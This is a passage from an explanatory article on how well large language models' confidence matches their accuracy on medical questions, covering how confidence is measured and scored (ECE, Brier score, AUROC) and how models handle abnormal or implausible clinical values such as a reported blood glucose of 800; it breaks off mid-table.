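# Calibration and the handling of abnormal clinical values by large language models

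## Medical answers, confidence and abnormal values

Many people now put medical questions to large language models, which are programs that generate text. Whether the answers are safe to use depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. It also depends on how the model handles abnormal, implausible or missing clinical values, such as laboratory results, blood pressures and temperatures. These two issues are easily confused because both seem to be about how careful the model is.

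Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, describe a consultation in which a doctor asks a patient with diabetes how their blood sugars have been, offering "low one hundreds" and "two hundreds" as a rough scale. The patient thinks their blood sugar has been "under control" but gives the figure as eight hundred. Li and colleagues read this as 800 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood), which is at least eight times an ordinary fasting level and, if accurate, means the patient needs emergency care. They hold that sound clinical reasoning here means verifying the number or finding out whether the patient misreported it.

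The patient never gives a unit for the 800. Li and colleagues supply mg/dL, and they are surely right, because 800 millimoles per litre would be about 14,400 mg/dL, which nobody could survive. The English dialogues in their collection are role-played, so the number doesn't come from a real blood sample. "It's a hundred" and "it's eight hundred" also sound very similar, and a hundred would fit "under control" rather well. Li and colleagues worked from text alone, and the text doesn't show which the patient said, either to them or to a model given only the words.

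The model must judge how sure to be of its answer and whether to accept the reported number. It should be close to certain that a glucose of 800 mg/dL is dangerous. Whether this patient has a glucose of 800 is a separate question. Much of the conversation is evidence against it, though people with very high glucose sometimes feel tolerably well.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the 800 is a true reading. If it is true, the patient is in danger with probability 0.99; if it is a slip, with probability 0.02. Then the chance that the patient is in danger is

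0.30 × 0.99 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 0.31.

A confidence of 99% in the statement "this patient's blood sugar is dangerous" is reasonable if we assume the reading is correct, and 31% is reasonable if we allow for the reading being wrong. The two confidences are the same in an exam question, because the examiner stipulates the facts, but they can differ for a real patient.

A model could state the lower figure, 31%, and be perfectly calibrated without ever asking the patient to read the meter again. The percentage doesn't show where the doubt comes from, so it isn't obvious that good calibration alone would make a model question a bad value.

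### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A three-paragraph reply takes several hundred repetitions. The probabilities come from training, in which developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then train it further by rewarding answers that people or automated graders prefer. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer, and some can search the web or open files while producing a reply.

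The model processes the patient's "eight hundred" as tokens, like the rest of the text. Unless a developer has added a separate check, no step compares the number with a table of possible blood sugars. The model can still produce a question about the number, and will tend to if training has made one likely after such a figure. But the words "under control" in the same text may make a reassuring reply more likely.

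These are probabilities of text, so a high probability on the word "normal" means that the word is a likely next token. Often the statement is also true, but sometimes the probability only reflects what the user wrote a line earlier. If the user asks for a percentage, the model generates that as text too. Researchers have to measure how well either number tracks the truth.

### Who asks, and where the numbers come from

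In June 2026, 34% of US adults used AI chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, according to a survey of 3,488 people (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to help understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use was much more common among people under 30 (44%) than among those 65 and over (17%), who generally have more tests.

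Health is a common use of ChatGPT. According to company figures in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026), more than 230 million people worldwide were asking it about health or wellness each week at the start of 2026. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts the daily number above 40 million. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* provides independent data from nearly 74,000 people in the United States who shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations. About one conversation in ten was mainly about health, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects. Participants opted in, so they may not be representative of the population.

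In a March 2026 poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, 58% of adults who had used AI for advice on physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The remaining four in ten or so had no clinician to catch a misread number.

Doctors use these systems as well. The AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. That figure covers AI of every kind. *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, gives a breakdown in which 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 19% to draft replies to patients' messages and 17% for help with diagnosis. OpenEvidence, a company that makes a health AI tool for clinicians, estimates that 40% of US doctors use its tool every day,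 according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

These users get their numbers to a model in different ways, each prone to different errors. A patient who quotes a meter reading from memory can drop a digit or a unit. Carers add a further step because they relay someone else's numbers. In October 2026, US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about someone else's health care, according to an OpenAI estimate in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. Since July, eligible US users have also been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A connected record will usually include the unit and the date, which a remembered number often lacks, but it also passes on any errors it contains.

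### Five kinds of value

Fasting blood glucose, the sugar level after a night without food, can serve as the example for all the terms.

| Kind of value | Meaning | Fasting glucose, in mg/dL | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the reference interval ("abnormal") | The reference interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of results from a healthy population | The interval is about 70 to 99; 104 lies just outside it and 230 far outside | Interpret it with the rest of the case; perhaps repeat the test |
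| Critical | A possible result so far from normal that someone must act at once | 35, or 520 | Reach the patient now |
| Implausible | A recorded value more likely to be an error than a true measurement | 800, from someone who feels well and reports good control | Check where it came from, and keep open that it may be true |
| Impossible | A value that cannot occur in a living patient | 80,000, which would be a syrup | Discard it and find the real one |
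| Missing | No usable result | "My sugar was fine", with no number | Ask for it, or state what cannot be concluded without it |

Glucose doesn't fit the first row exactly, because doctors set its upper limit largely by the risk of diabetes and not strictly by the 95% rule. Each laboratory sets its own critical limits, which for glucose are commonly around 40 to 50 at the low end and 400 to 500 at the high end.

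The boundary between critical and implausible values is harder to draw, because the same number can fall on either side. A glucose reading of 800 mg/dL from a hospital laboratory is critical and believable if the patient is drowsy and dehydrated. The same reading from a cheerful patient at a routine appointment is probably a mistake. A mistake is even more likely if the patient says the reading came from a home meter, since most home meters stop at about 600 and show "HI" above that. Whether a value is implausible therefore depends on its source and the patient as well as the number, and asking where the reading came from may help more than reasoning about the number itself.

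Fixed cut-offs alone cannot separate recording errors from true abnormal values. *A clustering approach for detecting implausible observation values in electronic health records* comes with limits that count a blood glucose as implausibly high only above 1,000 (presumably in mg/dL), so the patient's 800 would pass. The same limit would flag as errors the true readings above 1,000 that doctors see in severe, untreated diabetes. The low limit for glucose is zero, so a reading of 5.5 would also pass, although anyone with a true glucose of 5.5 mg/dL would be unconscious or close to death. Almost certainly someone has recorded that reading in millimoles per litre, and 5.5 mmol/L is an ordinary result, equal to about 99 mg/dL. For potassium, a blood salt that affects the heartbeat, the upper limit is 30, although Li and colleagues class 10.9 mmol/L as life-threatening. Limits this wide will catch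 some misplaced decimal points but miss many errors that a clinician would question.

Missing values are also less clear-cut than they look in the table. A value can be missing because nobody ordered the test or because the patient has forgotten the result. The value "eight hundred" is partly missing because it lacks a unit, a time, and any mention of whether the patient had eaten. A model that fills these gaps without saying so makes assumptions that the patient can't see.

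### Why abnormal does not mean ill

By the definition of the reference interval, 5% of healthy people fall outside it on any one test, half of them above and half below. A single test therefore leaves a healthy person inside the interval with probability 0.95. If a healthy person has 20 tests, and the results are independent of one another, the chance that all 20 fall inside is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one result outside is

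1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So 64% of perfectly healthy people would come away from 20 such tests with something marked abnormal.

The tests in a real blood panel aren't independent. Sodium and chloride tend to move together, and so do haemoglobin and the volume of red cells. Abnormal results therefore cluster in fewer healthy people, and the share with at least one is somewhat below 64%. But 20 tests still produce an average of one abnormal result per healthy person, because averages add up whether or not the tests are related.

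Most of these results lie just past the limit, such as a 104, so the argument does not imply that an 800 is harmless. A result inside the interval also does not prove that someone is well. If the glucose of a person on insulin has fallen from 250 to 75 in two hours, the latest reading is normal, but it may soon be dangerously low.

A fifth of US adults now use chatbots to explain lab results, so this problem is common. A model that warned about every result marked abnormal would alarm most of the healthy people who pasted in a long panel, but one that routinely dismissed such results would eventually reassure someone with a disease. The model has to consider how far the value is outside the reference range, what else is abnormal and who the patient is.

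### Too much confidence and too much doubt

A model is well calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. (The formulas that turn this into a score come with the methods for obtaining a confidence in the first place.)

A model can err in either direction, and both errors can hurt people. The more familiar danger is overconfident reassurance, where a patient reads a firm statement that a result is nothing to worry about and stays at home. The firm wording itself does harm because it removes the cue that might have sent the patient to ask someone else. Overconfident alarm can also send a healthy person to an emergency department over a value of 104.

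Excessive doubt is less safe than it looks. If a model attaches the same warning to every answer, users cannot tell which answers need checking, and many will stop reading the warnings. Needless follow-up also costs money, causes worry, and leads to further tests, which, by the arithmetic above, will produce abnormal results of their own. In a comment for Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, says the difficulty lies at the clinical extremes, "where judgment separates missed emergencies from needless alarm".

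Doubting a value can do harm in the same way. If the patient's 800 is real, a reply that treats it as a typing error and moves on to diet is as dangerous as one that accepts "under control", though it may sound more careful. A better reply would leave open whether the value is correct and tell the patient that 800 mg/dL would be an emergency. It would ask for a repeat reading now and send them for urgent care if the reading is confirmed, if they cannot repeat it at once, or if they are drowsy, vomiting or very thirsty. That advice is well worth giving even at a 31% chance of danger.

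## How a model's confidence is obtained and scored

A language model has no built-in measure of how sure it is, so researchers have to construct one from something the model produces. They mostly use a percentage that it writes on request, the probabilities it computes for its next token, the agreement among several replies to the same question, or the hedging words in its prose. These measures may not track the same quantity. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models from 2024 and found that the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with the agreement among their sampled answers, or with a signal taken from their internal activations. A reported figure for "the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers obtained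 it.

### Asking for a percentage

The simplest way to obtain a model's confidence is to prompt it to answer and then give a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is right. This method, called verbalized confidence, works with any chatbot because it needs no special access, and it takes only one reply. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the number tracks accuracy.

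Models' verbalized confidence clusters near the top of the scale. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies to each of a large set of mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the replies had a confidence below 50%, and confidence was high for wrong answers too. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which confidence averaged 94% whether the model's explanation was good or bad. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 open models and found that some verbalized confidences were too low, falling below 25% on four-option questions, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

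A model's stated confidence also depends heavily on how one asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked models for their confidence in three forms: a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels running from "certain" to "no idea", and a bet scored +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for passing. The forms did not appear to measure the same thing. The rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would mean that they ranked the questions identically.

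The bet is the most informative of these, because we can calculate what a model should do. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. A model that is truly 90% sure should therefore always answer. Of 15,000 whole-number replies, 13,121 gave a confidence of 90 or higher, but in 27% of those cases the same model declined to answer under the bet. These models have at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may well be more consistent.

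Verbalized confidence depends not only on the model but also on when researchers request it and how they word the prompt. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence requested before the model solved a problem with confidence requested afterwards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, the chance that a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.50 beforehand, no better than a coin toss, and 0.79 afterwards. The wording of the prompt can make a comparable difference. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. When Hsiao added a warning about past overconfidence and an instruction to argue both sides first, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 8.9 to 3.8 percentage points.

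### Reading the token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can stop the model at the point where the letter of its answer is due and read the probability of each letter. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the usual method rescales the letters to add up to 1:

confidence in A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)].

Suppose the four answer letters have probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 is on words such as "The". The model's answer is A, and its confidence is A's share of the probability on the four letters, 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. Terranova and colleagues found that this measure was the best calibrated of the four sources on general multiple-choice questions, and that verbalized percentages were the worst. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant made token probabilities better at ranking answers but less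 well calibrated.

The method is much harder to apply to ordinary sentences. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an overall probability of 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. An answer of twenty such tokens has a probability of about 0.12, though it may mean the same thing. Averaging over the tokens removes the penalty for length, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, concede that this has "little theoretical justification". The average still depends on wording, and a fluent but false sentence can have a high one. When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and used the mean token probability as the confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.54.

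Token probabilities are also harder to interpret as confidence when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Once the reasoning concludes that the answer is B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* leaves this problem to future work. Scores cluster even without long reasoning. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), 65% to 94% of the scores from Llama-70B and GPT-4o-mini were above 0.99.

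Anyone who runs an open model can read its token probabilities, but the company behind a commercial model decides whether to release them. Hsiao reports that Anthropic's Claude has never returned them and that Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but not in 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT models still returned them as of GPT-5.4. A hospital safety check that relies on these probabilities could stop working with the model's next release.

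A clinician who can see a model's probabilities can easily misread them. If a prompt describes a patient and ends "Does the patient have sepsis?", the probability of "Yes" is the probability that the model will produce that word, which is not necessarily the patient's chance of having sepsis. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested whether it could be used as the chance of disease. They converted the records of 660 hospital patients, including vital signs and laboratory results, into text and asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B about sepsis, arrhythmia (a disturbed heart rhythm) and congestive heart failure. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure in 11%.

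The token probabilities always lay between 0.323 and 0.337, whether or not the patient had heart failure, and they ranked patients no better than chance. A reader who took them to mean a one-in-three risk of heart failure would have estimated three times the true average. In the words of the paper's subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", the chance of disease before a test result is known. When asked for a percentage, the models gave figures that ranked patients hardly any better, and a conventional classifier trained on the same records outperformed both methods.

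### Asking the same question again

Because the software picks each token partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. Sampling consistency turns this into a measure. The researcher asks N times, often ten or twenty, takes the most common answer as the model's answer, and uses its share of the votes as the confidence:

confidence = (number of replies that give the most common answer) / N.

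If a model answers the same question ten times and chooses B seven times, its confidence in B is taken to be 70%. This method needs only the model's replies, so it works on closed models, but sampling N replies takes N times as much computation as sampling one. With ten samples, the share of the most frequent answer can take only ten values.

The winning share ignores how the remaining votes fall. Five replies of A, A, A, B, B and five of A, A, A, B, C both give 60%, though the second set is more scattered. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, therefore also use entropy, a measure of spread. If p_i is the share of replies that choose option i, and there are k options, their score is

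1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i.

The score is 1 when all replies agree and 0 when they divide evenly among the options. With five options, the two sets above score 0.58 and 0.41. There is no reason to expect answers that score 0.58 to be right 58% of the time, even though the score lies between 0 and 1 like a probability. Han and colleagues also tried a hybrid, which multiplies an option's share of the votes by the average confidence the model stated for it. An option with 12 of 20 votes and a mean stated confidence of 80% gets 48%.

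Counting votes is easy when the answers are letters. For free text, the researcher first has to decide which replies are the same answer, which is the purpose of semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model can judge.
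3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c to get P(c), and compute the entropy over the groups: −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Without token probabilities, the share of answers in each group can stand in for P(c), and Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version worked about as well. One of their example questions is which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutant form called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes gives G12D. Suppose that seven of ten replies mean G12C and three mean G12D, all in different words. The entropy over exact wordings is ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the highest possible for ten replies, and would be the same if all ten meant G12C. Semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61, and would be zero if all ten meant G12C.

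Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, one from the life sciences, with Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. A right answer scored better than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy over wordings. These models are now old, but the method doesn't depend on them.

The grouping can go wrong. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' cases, some replies dated an event to 1 October 1998 and others just to 1998, and the method counted this as disagreement. More fundamentally, the method only detects errors that vary from one reply to the next. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten replies, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't address such cases. The same limit applies to bad inputs. If a patient mistakenly reports a blood sugar of 800, all ten replies start from that number and may agree on what to do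 about it.

### Reading the hedges

Most people judge a model's confidence from phrases such as "this is probably nothing serious" or "it could be an infection", without seeing a percentage. To measure how people interpret such wording, Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write answers with many different hedges, then asked up to ten people in each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each wording suggested. The result for each hedge is a curve over the range from 0 to 100%. The English-speaking raters' ranges were 23 points wide on average, so a single value for "probably" would hide much of the disagreement. To score new text, a program uses the values of the most similar rated expressions, with an average error of about 7.5 points.

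Estimating a model's confidence from the wording of its reply requires only the reply, and it comes closest to what a patient takes away. But the estimate depends on the reader as much as on the model. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values than most others to expressions of low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to expressions of high certainty. The same model could therefore be overconfident for one audience and about right for another.

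The hedges may also have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* reviews earlier work that found models hedge little and inconsistently. In one of those studies, models explained probabilities less often when the situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. If that holds in medicine, models would hedge least in the conversations where patients most need it.

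### Scoring the confidence

However researchers obtain the confidence, scoring starts from a list of answers. Each answer has a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome z, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far the confidences depart from perfect calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten or fifteen bins of equal width, and computes

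ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The best possible score is zero.

Adaptive calibration error draws the bins differently, so that each holds the same number of predictions. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, define it for a model that gives a probability to each of K possible answers, with R bins for each:

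ACE = (1 / KR) Σ_k Σ_r |acc(r, k) − conf(r, k)|.

For each possible answer k, acc(r, k) is how often k is correct among the predictions in bin r, and conf(r, k) is the average probability the model gave k in that bin. The sum over k matters in diagnosis because a doctor may also care about the second or third disease on the list. When a chatbot gives one confidence for its chosen answer, K is 1 and the formula is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across bins with equal numbers of predictions.

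The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)².

Lower is better. It also has a property that ECE lacks. If an answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected penalty for stating c is

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)²,

which is smallest when c equals q. The best policy is always to state the true chance.

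Discrimination is about whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), comes down to comparing every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs).

A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

### One hundred answers

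Suppose that a model answers 100 medical questions and gives one of three confidences each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0 |

It gets 75 right, and

ECE = 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.12.

For the Brier score, a right answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sums for the three rows are 10.95, 6.60 and 2.40. Their total, 19.95, divided by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.1995. The 12 wrong answers at 95% account for more than half of it.

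There are 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 708 of them, and 789 are ties, so

AUROC = (708 + 394.5) / 1,875 = 0.588.

Suppose a second model gives the same 100 answers but assigns 75% confidence to each. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, which is better than the first model's. But every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

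Replacing the first model's three confidence figures with the accuracies in the table (80%, 70% and 60%) lowers ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.183. AUROC stays at 0.588 because the order of the answers doesn't change.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% or 60% | 0.12 | 0.1995 | 0.588 |
| Always 75% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |
| 80%, 70% or 60% | 0 | 0.183 | 0.588 |

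The Brier scores make more sense once we split them up, with a formula that comes from weather forecasting:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each group departs from the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers, and here it is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The original confidences score 0.0165 − 0.0045 + 0.1875 = 0.1995. Relabelling them removes the reliability term, 0.0165, and leaves the other two unchanged. For the constant 75% confidence, reliability and resolution are both zero, so it scores 0.1875.

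Calibration and discrimination are therefore separate properties, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) notes that either can fail on its own. Correction methods such as temperature scaling can repair calibration by mapping confidence values to new ones, but improving discrimination requires new information about which answers are wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) points out that AUROC does not measure calibration, since rescaling the confidence values leaves it unchanged.

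Real models show the same pattern. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27 for the stated confidence of four models. Relabelling on a separate set of questions cut this to between 0.005 and 0.032. But the AUROC of the stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, and this kind of relabelling could not improve it.

Something close to the constant 75% occurs in published work. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) compares ways of improving stated confidence on questions about medical images, and finds that some get a low ECE by moving every confidence towards the average accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues saw the same effect on 842 questions of fact and mathematics, of which their models got 28% right. Judged by ECE alone, stated confidence after rescaling was better than sampling consistency (0.037 against 0.070). But consistency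 was more useful, with twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

Changing the difficulty of the questions can expose a model that always gives the same confidence. A model that always gives 75% has an ECE of 0 only if it is right 75% of the time. On harder questions, where it gets half right, its ECE is 0.25. *Just how sure are you?* uses three sets of medical questions for this reason, with accuracies of roughly 65%, 47% and 22%. On the hardest set, no method got an AUROC above 0.51. The near-constant token probabilities that Gao and colleagues found behave similarly, with an ECE of 0.07 for sepsis, which was common among the patients, but 0.21 to 0.25 for heart failure, which was rare.

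This is a reason to doubt that good calibration alone would make a model question a bad value. The constant model would attach 75% confidence to a reply about a glucose of 104 and to a reply about a glucose of 800. It is perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, but its confidence does not depend on the patient's numbers.

### How the scores can mislead

ECE depends on how the confidence scale is divided into bins. For example, suppose a model gives 50 answers at 92% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 98%, of which 45 are right. Its confidence is 8 points too low in the first group and 8 points too high in the second. With ten equal-width bins, both groups fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the groups are separated and the ECE is 0.08. AUROC is about 0.24 because wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than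 right ones. Nixon and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation, and add that one or two bins often dominate the score because most predictions have high confidence.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found in simulations that bins with equal numbers of answers give estimates closer to the true calibration error than bins of equal width. Equal-count bins suit token probabilities better than verbalized percentages, though. If a model states 95% confidence for 60 answers, equal-count bins have to split them arbitrarily, and it seems simpler to treat each stated percentage as its own group, as in the worked example.

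Small samples inflate the ECE of a well-calibrated model. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier on 200 examples with 15 bins, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance deviations in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. If a bin holds nine answers with a true accuracy of 75%, the observed accuracy will differ from 75% by about 12 percentage points on average, purely by chance.

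Medical studies are often this small. Han and colleagues used 94 ultrasound cases and ten bins. Their lowest ECE was 0.098, for GPT-5 with the hybrid score, and how much of that is due to chance depends on how the scores were spread over the bins. The ranking measures are also uncertain. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.767 (95% CI 0.668 to 0.866) with the hybrid score and 0.719 (0.613 to 0.826) with its first stated confidence, which is weak evidence for preferring one to the other. Resampling the cases shows how much a score would vary, but it doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE.

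Researchers often pool questions from many specialties to get a larger sample, but pooling can hide miscalibration within each specialty. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets 45 of 50 dermatology questions and 35 of 50 toxicology questions right. Its pooled accuracy is also 80%, so the ECE is 0, even though its confidence is 10 points too low in dermatology and 10 points too high in toxicology. A toxicologist who relied on the pooled ECE would trust the model's confidence too much.

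Pooling can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to 100 easy dermatology questions and gets 90 right, then gives 60% to 100 hard toxicology questions and gets 60 right. Confidence is constant within each specialty, so AUROC is 0.5 for each, but the pooled AUROC is 0.70. The increase reflects only which specialty is harder, which a doctor probably knew, and doesn't help identify which toxicology answers to doubt. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar effect when they adjusted the confidences separately for each model and question set. The pooled correlation between stated confidence and the internal signal rose from 0.09 to 0.83, which they attributed mostly to differences in difficulty.

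One remedy is to compute the score within each specialty and then average the results, much as Nixon and colleagues do for separate classes. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, which compares English with African languages, instead sorts the questions into tenths by difficulty and averages the AUROC across them. Both remedies make the small-sample problem worse, since dividing 94 cases among ten specialties leaves about nine in each.

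All four measures also assume that every answer is either right or wrong. That works for exam questions with a marked option. According to *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering*, a survey by Wang, Mercer and colleagues (2025), evaluators score free text by comparing it with a reference answer, using exact match or overlapping words, or by asking clinicians to apply a rubric. They sometimes use several reference answers to allow for different phrasings. The survey warns that automatic scoring may not be enough in medicine's grey areas, where guidelines change or experts disagree.

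The grading rule can change the calibration result by as much as a change of model would. Suppose that 10 of the 75 right answers in the worked example named the correct disease but suggested a doubtful dose. A strict grader would mark them wrong, leaving 65 right, and the ECE would rise from 0.12 to 0.22 with the same answers and confidence scores. The ECE from a study that scores free text is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports its grading rule.

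Breaking a long reply into single claims and grading each one can help. Farquhar and colleagues split 21 biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims, marked each one true or false, and measured its uncertainty separately. A medical reply would contain some claims that can be marked this way, such as "a fasting glucose of 800 mg/dL is an emergency". But "repeat the reading now, and go to hospital if it is confirmed" is advice, and its quality depends on how the patient is, how soon they can get another reading and how far away the hospital is. Two careful doctors could mark it differently, leaving no agreed 0 or 1 to put into the formula.

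## How well confidence matches accuracy on medical questions

Most researchers who measure calibration in medicine use multiple-choice exams, because free-text medical advice often lacks an agreed right answer. Strong models now get around 90% of these exam questions right. Their stated confidence is usually higher than that, and in most studies it differs little between right and wrong answers.

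### Six models and twenty specialties

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical examinations. They drew 100 at random from each of 20 specialties. In a second prompt, they sent each model the question with its own answer and asked it to "rate the uncertainty" from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). The wording is slightly contradictory, since a model that took "uncertainty" literally would give its surest answers the lowest numbers, but the calibration errors are too low for that to have happened often.

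| Model | Right | Wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 8.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 11.4% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.6% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0.127 |

All figures are averages over the 20 specialties. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, which Boie and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is almost the same as its error rate. A model that states 100% confidence for every answer would have an ECE equal to its error rate, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 1 minus the accuracy. Gemini therefore probably gave scores close to 100 nearly all the time. Its fifth place may reflect how it uses the confidence scale more than how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones.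 Boie and colleagues give a similar caveat about comparing models from different companies.

A constant confidence of 90% would have had a lower ECE than any model in the table. Gemini's accuracy averaged 90.4% across specialties, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, so a fixed 90% would have differed from its accuracy by an average of at most about 3.3 points, an ECE of about 0.033. The lowest ECE in the table was 0.060. But a fixed 90% would have an AUROC of only 0.5. Boie and colleagues report ECE without AUROC, so their ranking doesn't show which model's confidence would be most useful.

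They also write that an ECE of 0.10 implies confidently wrong recommendations in "at least one in ten decisions". That doesn't follow, because ECE is an average gap and not an error rate. Here are four invented sets of 100 answers, each with a single stated confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right | ECE | Wrong | Wrong with confidence of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
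| 60% | 50 | 0.10 | 50 | 0 |
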